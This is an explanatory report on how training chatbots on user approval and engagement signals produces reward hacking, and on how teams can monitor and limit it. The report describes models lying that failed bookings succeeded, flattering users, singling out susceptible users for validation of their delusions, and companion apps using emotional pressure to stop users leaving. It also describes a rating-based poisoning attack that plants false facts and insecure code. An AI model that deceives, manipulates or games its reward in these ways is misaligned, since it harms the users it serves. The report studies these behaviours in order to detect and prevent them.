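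### Whether the users were too easy to fool

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be gameable, so it isn't surprising that a model learned to game them. They accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails. They reply that they set out to show that manipulation can emerge, and that the 2% result means it can do so even if only a few real users give ratings like these. They also think such ratings are plausible, because people like to hear that they are right, judge an answer before they see its consequences, and can't see what a chatbot does in the background.

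This reply is convincing for the booking lies. A user doesn't have to be gullible to be pleased by a confirmed booking, and a traveller who discovers the lie at the airport has already given the thumbs-up. The reply is less convincing for the targeting of susceptible users. In the simulation, a user's profile reliably predicted how they would rate harmful advice, and every conversation received a rating. Meta's users gave hearts to one message in 1,000. If 2% of those hearts came from susceptible users, a million messages would yield about 20 examples, mixed in with hearts sent for other reasons. Researchers could test whether targeting still occurs when the simulated ratings are rarer and the cues less reliable.

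Simulated users may also have weaknesses that people don't share. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training agents with a user played by one AI model and testing them with a user played by another. In one training setup, performance with the unfamiliar user rose at first and then fell, as the agent came to rely on the first model's habits. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users can be sycophantic, agreeing with an agent's mistakes and rewarding it for them. In three of Williams and colleagues' four settings, the same Llama model they were training also played the users, so some of the learned tactics might work only on Llama.

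Evidence from real raters partly supports both sides. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and found that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. These preferences are weak, and they were often strongest where the user was right.

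The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. It was 3.4 in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played users, and -2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena voters most resemble people who press thumbs-up in a product. If a company trains on such votes, it may reward agreement in the conversations where agreement does the most damage, even if the average preference for agreement looks harmless.

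Training on real users' reactions can still produce answers that people prefer. The two main versions of the model that Jin and colleagues trained on WildChat beat the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of human comparisons. But these comparisons again measure preference, so they can't show whether the model also learned to flatter.

### A newer simulation, with some real buyers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) repeated the basic idea with two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters who chose between the messages. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages, and one method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then used another AI model to check the messages for five kinds of fault, such as misrepresenting a product or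 spreading disinformation.

The fault became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's posts, where disinformation rose 188.6%, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell under both training methods, from 7.8% to 6.6% with one and 5.5% with the other, so winning an audience doesn't always require more disinformation.

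El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This is good evidence that what a model learns from a simulated audience can work on people. It provides little evidence about deception, because training raised the rate of misrepresentation in those pitches only from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is too small a change to explain a 12-point lead.

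### What has appeared in real products

The evidence from live products covers the milder faults much better than the serious ones.

| Behaviour | Best evidence that training on approval causes it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| More cheerful tone | Meta's randomised hearts experiment | A test of factual accuracy |
| Needless goodbyes and fewer questions | The same experiment | Figures for conversation length |
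| Flattery | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | A version trained without the thumbs ratings |
| Encouraging harmful plans | Simulated users; GPT-4o also urged people to act on impulse | A controlled test with real users |
| Lying about failed tasks | Simulated users | Any test with real ratings |
| Singling out susceptible users | Simulated users | Any test with real ratings |

Some evidence from real people indirectly supports the simulations. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's judgements taught models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators weren't users of a product, though, and the stakes were lower. Thumbs ratings of Claude conversations also suggest that real users sometimes approve of answers that distort their judgement, so the incentive to give such answers exists outside simulations.

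The lack of field evidence for targeting isn't very reassuring, because the published tests would probably have missed it. Meta measured safety violations on a fixed set of prompts, and it measured hearts across all users. A chatbot that behaved badly with 2% of people could do well on both measures.

A description of the user can make a chatbot's answer worse, even without training on that user's approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a description of a fictional user before that user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average. Earlier conversation from a different fictional user also increased agreement, so the effect was less precisely targeted than the one Williams and colleagues found.

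A company could find out whether such training makes this worse by sending a chatbot the same message with different user profiles, before and after training on real ratings, and checking whether the replies differ more afterwards. It could then test the effect on volunteers, using the method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The paper's experiments on public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India, measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. Both measurements are necessary because a model may use manipulative tactics without changing anyone's mind, or change minds with honest arguments.

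## Products built to maximise conversation length and return visits

Meta's chatbot, trained on heart reactions, said goodbye too often, and its researchers treated that as a fault. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to want a chatbot that keeps people talking. If conversations get longer, the company has met its target, even if users would rather have stopped.

If a team uses the regenerate rate to judge its answers and the rate stops tracking quality, it may release a worse model by mistake. But a company whose goal is time spent can knowingly make its product worse for users and still profit. Suppose an app's advertising revenue is proportional to the minutes people spend on it. A change to the chatbot makes every session 10% longer but irritates 5% of users so much that they leave. Total time changes by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, so revenue rises by 4.5%. Better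 measurement wouldn't alter the decision unless the company also cared what the extra minutes did for people.

Subscriptions change the incentive, because long conversations use computing power but bring in no extra fee. A company that sells subscriptions mainly needs people to come back often enough to renew.

### Chai's experiment with longer conversations

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) openly describe how the company optimised for engagement. They assume that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often, and they judge the chatbot by conversation length and return visits.

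They took their training labels from what users did. One label marked a reply as engaging if the user sent at least one more message (two more, in later tests). Another marked it as engaging if the user didn't regenerate it. They also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. They trained small reward models to predict these labels. The app then used best-of-n sampling to choose each reply from four candidates, so the chatbot's weights stayed the same.

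If a product labels replies by whether the conversation continued, it counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure. Suppose a chatbot calms someone who can't sleep before a job interview enough that they put the phone down. That reply gets the same label as one so dull that the user gave up.

Reward models trained on 12 million examples made conversations 51% longer on average when used to choose replies likely to keep the conversation going, and 21% longer when used to choose replies that users were unlikely to regenerate. Irvine and colleagues then ran a thirty-day A/B test of three reward models, each with a separate group of new users. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

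| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerate rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | -8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | -7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | -8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in retention, 12.6 points below that of the model trained on regenerates. If the paper's margins are standard errors, the gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. Conversation length and return visits are therefore different goals, and a company may have to choose between them. One possible reason is that a chatbot can prolong a conversation by leaving things unfinished, whereas a regenerate identifies a reply that disappointed the user, and disappointed users are less likely to return.

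Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that a rise of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a 30% gain in retention, but the version that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 17% longer.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that picking replies for engagement raises engagement, though the paper is an unfinished draft with some results still marked "X%". It doesn't report how many users normally remain after thirty days, but if 10 in 100 do, the best version kept 13. Conversation length doesn't depend only on the replies, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. The researchers didn't measure whether users were better off, and the standard they had set didn't require it.

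Chai's researchers used the same measures in a later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024). For each reply, the app picked one of three fairly small models at random, and the mixture matched or beat the much larger GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A product that depends on long conversations has the most to gain when someone tries to end one. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied that moment in companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. Across three collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

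Researchers auditing six popular chatbot apps had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them marked the replies that used emotional pressure to keep the user there. These made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish; the share across all six apps is 31%.

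Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and De Freitas and colleagues think its purpose explains the difference. They may be right, but a single app can't establish that. Training for engagement may not explain the differences among the other five apps, because Chai had published its method for such training two years earlier and still had the lowest rate of the five. The choice of characters may also matter. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may give clingy replies because its fans enjoy them. Separating these causes would require access to the companies' prompts and training data.

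De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such replies by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

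| Reply to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
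| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The abstract gives the increase in engagement as up to 14 times. The multiple is that large mainly because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost no messages. The largest gain in time was only 82 seconds, but over millions of sessions that leaves room for a lot of advertising.

All the further messages would count as engagement in a log, yet many came from people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. One wrote, "You can't stop me". When the chatbot told another person that it existed solely for them, they answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". In 43% of the conversations people were polite, as they would be when saying goodbye to a person.

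Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained part of the extra engagement. When De Freitas and colleagues tested the "one more thing" tactic again with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

People who read the clingier replies were more inclined to quit the app and to warn others, so a company that tracks retention might remove those replies out of self-interest. The "one more thing" hook added the most time and no measurable wish to quit, so a company might never spot a problem with it in retention data. That result is less certain than the others. People were judging an app they had never used, after one exposure, and the farewell used for comparison was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some of them off too. A hook that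 works once could also become tiresome with repeated use.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social media companies faced this problem before chatbot companies did, so researchers have had longer to test whether people want what they engage with. Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter, which ranked its default timeline by how likely each user was to reply to, like or otherwise engage with a tweet. They collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked timeline, and the first ten that person would have seen if Twitter had listed the newest tweets from the accounts they followed. They then asked each participant about both sets, so differences in taste between users can't explain the result.

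Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But the ranking favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other side, and participants didn't prefer the political tweets it selected. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that the ranking was fine.

Elon Musk, who owned the company, gained the most from ranking, appearing 1,236 more times in the ranked sets than in the chronological ones. Reuters lost the most, appearing 518 fewer times, partly because a news agency posts so often that it takes up a large share of any list ordered by time.

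Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may have shown people more from their own political side. Asking people what they want therefore has different faults from counting clicks.

### Return visits at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a research organisation and started measuring its audience only after ChatGPT took off. In early 2023 it hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT, according to a *New York Times* investigation carried by Khaleej Times. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled colleagues asking why it mattered "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure, and it counted in favour of HH, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI soon withdrew for sycophancy.

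The withdrawal didn't end the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written were too sycophantic.

OpenAI already had some evidence that people who used ChatGPT heavily might not be doing well. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but the *Times* reports that the idea was neglected for months and that some employees thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. They had a point about cause and effect, because lonely people may turn to ChatGPT more. But a break reminder is easy to add, and a company could have tested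 one without settling that question. OpenAI introduced reminders in August 2025.

In October, after users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

OpenAI could meet that target without making ChatGPT harder to leave. Suppose 800 million people use it each week, on four days out of seven on average, which makes about 457 million a day. OpenAI could reach 480 million by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting existing users to come on 4.2 days a week instead of four. The daily total doesn't show whether growth came from new users or from existing users returning more often.

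*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a later *Wall Street Journal* article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a training method that staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions trained heavily in this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, and engineers kept relying on these choices even though some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

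In December 2025 Altman sent OpenAI staff a "code red" memo that called for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, interprets this as pursuing engagement even if that means more sycophancy. The phrase could equally mean filtering the signals more carefully.

The reporting shows that OpenAI used return visits to help choose which model to release and used users' preferences in training, but not that it trained any model directly to increase return visits.

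OpenAI's statements, however, leave room for optimising for return visits. In August 2025 it wrote that "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, but it defended return visits as a sign of usefulness. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published shortly before it began testing advertisements, OpenAI promised not to optimise for time spent and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. Advertising makes each visit worth more, and OpenAI also has reason to want more visits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling to keep subscribers.

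In March 2026 ChatGPT users began complaining about answers that ended with a teaser. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* includes one that followed a question about a haircut and hinted at "one very specific mistake stylists make". This is much the same hook as Jessie's "one more thing". Nine days after users compared examples on Reddit, OpenAI announced an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In May it announced a new default model that asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

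OpenAI doesn't explain there how the model picked up the habit. It could have come from training on users' choices or from imitating the way people write headlines. Removing the teasers counts in OpenAI's favour if they were keeping people in conversation, because the company gave up some engagement. If they were driving people away, OpenAI was protecting its engagement figures. An outsider would need the results of the update's A/B test to tell which was true.

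### When coming back is a good sign

The companies' case for return visits is reasonable. People tend to abandon tools that waste their time, and they can easily switch to a rival chatbot. Makers of companion apps can make the same argument, since De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which such chatbots eased loneliness. Someone who talks to one every evening may be getting the help they wanted.

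This holds best when the reason to return arises outside the product and the user can tell whether the last visit helped. A tenant who got the boiler mended with one email may come back when damp appears in the bedroom. It holds much less well when the product creates the reason, for example by promising a secret or claiming to have been lonely. Switching also has to be easy. A person who has told one chatbot about their life for a year would have to start again with another, so they may keep returning to one they no longer like much.

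A user who has to renew a subscription manually can consider the whole past month, while one answering a teaser is deciding only about the next ten seconds. Retention after thirty days is therefore better evidence of value than conversation length, although habit can raise both.

Even if most people return to a product because it is useful, a few may return because something has gone wrong. In the analysis that the *Times* cites, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, who are probably among those who return most often. If they all left, weekly users would fall by only 0.15%. Even a company that cared only about growth could therefore help them use the product less without losing much, but its growth figures would give it no reason to.

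To learn whether return visits reflect value, a company could ask users a few days later whether they were glad of the time they spent, much as Milli and colleagues asked about tweets. It could also offer a random group of users an easy way to limit their use. If many daily visitors set a limit, their visits overstate how much they want the product.

### Rules on engagement design

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. The orders only gather information. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates design, but only lightly. It requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable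 rewards that encourage people to keep chatting.

China's rules, which took effect in July 2026, go further. According to Just Security, they forbid providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that cause dependence or addiction, and from manipulating users' emotions to push them into decisions against their own interests. Products must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Some companies withdrew features in response instead of redesigning them. Caixin's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled the personas in their chatbots.

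Break reminders might help people who talk to a chatbot for hours, but they can't affect a hook that adds 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation. A rule about leaving addresses the hook more directly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes one in the draft of the Chinese measures, which required providers to offer a convenient way out and not obstruct users from ending a session. A chatbot that tells someone they can't go would seem to break such a rule. The "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest, is much less clearly a violation because the user remains free to close the app.

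## Noticing and limiting gaming in a running product

Anyone can see that a chatbot has started ending its answers with teasers, but only the company has the logs that show how fast the pattern is spreading and which metrics it is raising. A team can start with checks that need only those logs, then add slower ones, such as reading conversations and asking users how things turned out.

### Pairing signals

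For every signal it watches, the team should pick a partner that would get worse if the signal were improving for a bad reason.

| Signal | Partner | What the partner would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer regenerates | Abandonment | Users give up instead of asking again |
| More acceptances | Accepted text deleted later | Users accept suggestions they don't want |
| Fewer edits | Tasks finished | The model writes vaguely, or asks questions instead of working |
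| More thumbs-up | Errors in a fact-checked sample | The model flatters people or sounds too sure |
| Longer conversations | Users who say goodbye twice | The chatbot makes it hard to leave |

Suppose the regenerate rate falls from 6% to 5% after a release, while the share of conversations that users abandon rises from 12% to 14%. Better answers should have lowered both. More likely, some users who would have regenerated an answer now leave instead.

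The partner metric works best as a guardrail metric, which must not get worse however the main metric changes. If the team starts rewarding the partner metric too, the model may learn to improve both without giving better answers. For instance, it might reduce abandonment by ending each answer with a teaser.

### Keeping one signal out of reach

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed long-run effects. One participant described how a signal can stop being useful. A company notices that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, so it tries to raise seven-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day activity rises, but it no longer predicts much about activity at sixty days.

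At least one signal should therefore stay out of training, the team's targets and bonuses, and the routine choice between candidate models. The last of these is the easiest to forget. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company that picks its updates by A/B test is implicitly optimising for retention, even if it never trains on it.

A signal is useless if nobody ever acts on it. One compromise is to check it on fixed dates, perhaps four times a year, and to investigate bad results but never use the signal to choose a winner. Checking a signal four times a year creates far less optimization pressure than ranking thirty candidates by it.

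### Reading, waiting and asking again

A team that reads only conversations flagged by a user complaint or by a classifier that detected a known fault will miss faults that users enjoy and nobody has named yet, so it should also read a random sample. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example (1 - 0.99³⁰⁰). If it occurs in 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. The team should remove personal details before anyone reads the sample, and the readers shouldn't know which version of the model wrote each response.

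The team should also keep a small random group of users on an older model for several months. Facebook did something similar when it switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users were more active by most measures after a month, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but less active than everyone else after two years.

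Such reversals seem to be rare. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the workshop's participants thought reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content, as making a chatbot more flattering probably does. They also said that changes to a social media ranking are slow to take effect, needing about a month to reach half their eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect builds up exponentially, a seven-day test captures about 15% of it. Nie and colleagues tested Meta's character chatbots for seven days at a time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which describes practice at Microsoft, recommends running an experiment for longer when users are still adjusting to the change.

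Members of a long-run group miss real improvements, and engineers have to maintain two models and apply the same safety fixes to both. The comparison also combines every change since the old model, so it can show that something has gone wrong but not which release caused it. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to roll out new features, warns that most such groups run for a long time and end "without any learning". The team should write down in advance what differences it expects and when it will check for them. It should also count everyone it originally assigned to each group, including people who quit, because their quitting is part of the result.

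Finally, the team should ask some users later whether the result held up. In the simulated bookings that Williams and colleagues used, the model earned approval by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. A question sent after the travel date would have revealed the false claim. Not everyone replies, and people with a grievance may reply more often, so the team should look at the difference between two groups who got the same question.

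### What gaming looks like in the data

The easiest pattern to spot is one signal improving while the signal paired with it worsens. If the team has chosen its pairs well, a chart of the two signals is enough to show it.

Sometimes one phrase or behaviour spreads instead. Nie and colleagues look for this by counting features such as emojis and stock phrases in the answers their reward models score highly and in those they score poorly. This can reveal a bad incentive before the chatbot learns to follow it. They count these features again after each stage of training. Their model had come to overuse "OMG" (4.14%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). Removing such phrases from the training data cut repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

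Gains can also be concentrated in one group of users. An average improvement of one point may mean one point everywhere, or ten points in a tenth of conversations and none in the rest. The rise in hearts that Han and colleagues measured was largest in emotional conversations, which suggests that the chatbot had become more affectionate rather than better in general. A concentrated gain shows which conversations to read first, but it doesn't prove gaming, since a model that has improved at poetry should mostly please people who ask for poems.

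Teams are most likely to miss shifts at the boundaries in the data pipeline, where the software determines whether an event is recorded, scored or discarded. Cursor's model exploited one boundary with broken tool calls and another with needless clarifying questions, which monitoring revealed through a falling edit rate. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit any such boundary. A team can watch for this by counting what the pipeline discards, by reason and by model version. If a writing assistant's pipeline discards conversations without a finished draft, and their share rises from 5% to 9%, the model may have learned to leave difficult letters unfinished.

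### How many answers a test needs

To compare a rate between two groups, a team needs roughly this many answers in each:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average of the two rates and $d$ is the difference the team wants to detect. The 16 is $2(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, rounded, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level.

If the regenerate rate rises from 6.0% to 6.6%, $p$ is 0.063 and $d$ is 0.006, so the test needs about 26,000 answers per group. As with Meta's hearts, it needs more if the same people supply many of the answers. With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, it needs about 51,000 per group. Most large products can collect that many in days.

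Detecting changes in rare harms takes far more data. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 1,000 and a new model makes it 10% more common. Then $p$ is 0.00105 and $d$ is 0.0001, so each group needs about 1.7 million conversations. With 26,000 per group, the team would expect 26 harmful conversations in one group and 29 in the other, but chance moves each count by about five. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) also notes that detecting small effects can take millions of users.

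In Meta's heart experiment, hearts were about as rare as the harm in this example, and Han and colleagues had a million prompts per group. By their method of calculation, a test of that size would miss a real 9.7% rise about 44% of the time.

Harmful conversations are harder to count than hearts because users don't click a button to record them. Suppose an AI judge catches every harmful conversation but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The false alarms would outnumber the real cases by ten to one, and the number of conversations needed per group would rise from 1.7 million to about 18 million.

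A small A/B test can still detect a large increase in harm. If the harm became twice as common, a test with about 24,000 conversations per group would usually reveal it. But a small test that finds no difference doesn't rule out a modest rise in a rare harm.

The team needs targeted tests to compare the old and new models on a particular harm. It collects situations in which the harm is likely, such as a user hinting at quitting their medication, and gives the same ones to both models. If the old model fails 10% of them and the new one 20%, about 200 cases per model will usually show the difference. The cases should come from the company's own training conversations as well as from public tests. Williams and colleagues point out that only a model's developer can test it on the kind of conversations it trained on, which contain the cues that trigger what it learned. Targeted tests don't measure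 how often a harm occurs in ordinary use, and they cover only harms that somebody thought of, so the team also needs to keep reading random conversations.

### Limiting optimisation when a team trains on a signal

The simplest way to limit gaming is to give the signal a low weight and train several versions with different weights. Meta's experiment with hearts is the best public evidence for this. The version with the lower weight didn't keep repeating goodbyes, but its replies still included them too often, so a low weight reduces gaming without preventing it.

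Another common limit is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$E[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. All of Meta's versions had such a penalty, and the goodbyes appeared anyway. Since none went without it, the experiment can't show how much worse things would have been. Gao and colleagues, who measured the over-optimisation curves, found that in their setup the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

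The penalty is especially weak against rare habits because it depends on average drift. Raising "bye" from 0.72% of messages to 2.8% can add as little as 0.017 to the divergence, while picking the best of four answers adds about 0.64. Likewise, a model could treat 2% of its users very badly without drifting far on average.

A helpfulness threshold addresses the trade-off. In a weighted sum, a high score for hearts can make up for a less helpful answer. Suppose the score is 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × hearts. A plain answer with 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts scores 1.11. A version with a needless goodbye has 1.3 and 1.0, so it scores 1.21 and wins. If hearts count only when helpfulness is at least 1.4, the plain answer wins. Han and colleagues suggested such a rule but didn't test it. Reward scores may not be comparable between prompts, which would make a fixed threshold harder to use.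 Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations got systematically lower scores, so a fixed threshold would be stricter on them. Requiring each answer to be at least as helpful as the original model's answer to the same prompt would avoid that.

The over-optimisation curves are good evidence for early stopping, provided the team stops when an independent measure peaks. Meta's cap on how often its reward model may prefer a new version is a practical form of early stopping, and engagement grew again in the three versions that followed the failed one. Meta also changed its data and its instructions to annotators, so the cap may not be the only cause. Early stopping also doesn't help if the damage occurs before the team stops, and in Williams and colleagues' simulations, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

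Rewarding a model on later outcomes has the strongest argument behind it but the least evidence. OpenAI has blamed short-term feedback for sycophancy, and Jackson and colleagues expect later feedback to be "crisper", but neither company has published a comparison of early and late rewards. Late rewards are also scarce and soon out of date, so a team could use them to correct early rewards rather than replace them. For example, if follow-up questions show that drafts accepted within five seconds often cause trouble later, the team can give those acceptances less weight.

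A team should probably start with a low weight and early stopping, which are easy to implement and have some evidence behind them. The threshold looks more promising than the drift penalty against specific tricks like the goodbyes, but it needs testing.

### Reading a hack in plain language

All these limits act on a model whose habits are stored in billions of weights, where they are hard to read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and had a second AI model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to get a higher reward. Whatever the reward encourages then tends to appear in the instructions, where a person can read it.

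Biddulph and Carroll based one of their three test settings on Williams and colleagues' work. Simulated users described delusional ideas, and the reward favoured agreement, but only with users whose history showed that they trusted AI uncritically. The highest-scoring instructions were to classify each user as a "Believer" or a "Skeptic" and, for believers, to validate the idea, cite scientific-sounding support and never express doubt. With these instructions, the model agreed with the delusions of 92% of trusting users. When Biddulph and Carroll instead used ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward, the model learned the same behaviour, but its written reasoning rarely explained why it treated users differently.

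They then had another AI model delete the offending lines. Across the three settings, this reduced hacking and lowered the flawed reward, as it should, but raised the score on what the researchers wanted.

The method has limits in a product. In most runs, the rewriting model was explicitly told to look for hacks, and the editing model was told which hack to remove. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, so the method might never reveal some tricks. All the tricks were simple enough to carry out without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions also don't need to mention a fault the model already has, so if a chatbot flatters everyone from the start, they might not include one to flatter.

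Optimising a prompt against a reward model still seems an easy test to run before training on a signal. A team would need the reward model because live users can't react to every trial answer. Meta could have optimised a prompt against its heart predictor and checked whether the resulting prompt included an instruction to say goodbye. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a reward model built from real users' reactions.

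### Ratings from people who want to change the model

Some gaming comes from users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulations that one person with only a chat window and rating buttons could plant false claims and insecure coding patterns in a small model that was later trained on the ratings. A few hundred ratings were enough for some of these changes.

The attack worked even when honest ratings far outnumbered malicious ones. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose a false financial headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% without the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check would have missed the attack's effect. The attack was much less reliable when the model wrote its own answers. The model rarely stated the invented facts, though 60% of its programs contained insecure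 code. The models tested were also small, and commercial products may have defences that the researchers couldn't test.

The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings and much less on their share of the total, so limiting the number is a better defence than limiting the share. Nie and colleagues capped each character at 3% of the training conversations, which is sensible for keeping the data varied but too loose to protect against an attack, because 3% of a million conversations is 30,000. A fixed limit on ratings per account, combined with checks for many accounts acting together, is stricter.

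A team can also ignore ratings on answers whose content the user dictated, and avoid using ratings to teach the model facts or security practices. Before releasing a model, it can compare versions trained with and without a suspicious batch of ratings, and it should keep enough records to remove that batch later. Hillel and colleagues didn't test these defences. Filters will discard some honest ratings, especially from people with unusual interests, so the team should check whose feedback it is losing.

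A lot of harmful feedback, such as the praise from jailbreakers that Liu and colleagues found, comes from users who have no plan to change the model. The training data looks similar whether or not they have one.

### A monitoring plan for a writing assistant

Suppose an assistant drafts emails and letters for 2 million people a month, who request a million drafts a day. Users regenerate 6% of drafts and abandon 12%. The company trains on regenerates and edits, giving both a low weight. Each A/B test lasts 14 days and puts 1% of users in each group, so each group gets about 140,000 drafts. Another 2% of users stay on January's model until July.

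| Check | When | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerates and abandonment | Every A/B test | Abandonment rises 0.6 points | Release manager |
| Edits and finished messages | Every A/B test | Drafts copied or sent fall 1 point | Release manager |
| Gains by task and user group | Every A/B test | A tenth of drafts supplies over half the gain | Release manager |
| Spreading phrases | Every candidate | A phrase doubles and passes 1% of drafts | Head editor |
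| Targeted tests, 700 cases per harm | Every candidate | Failures rise 5 points | Safety lead |
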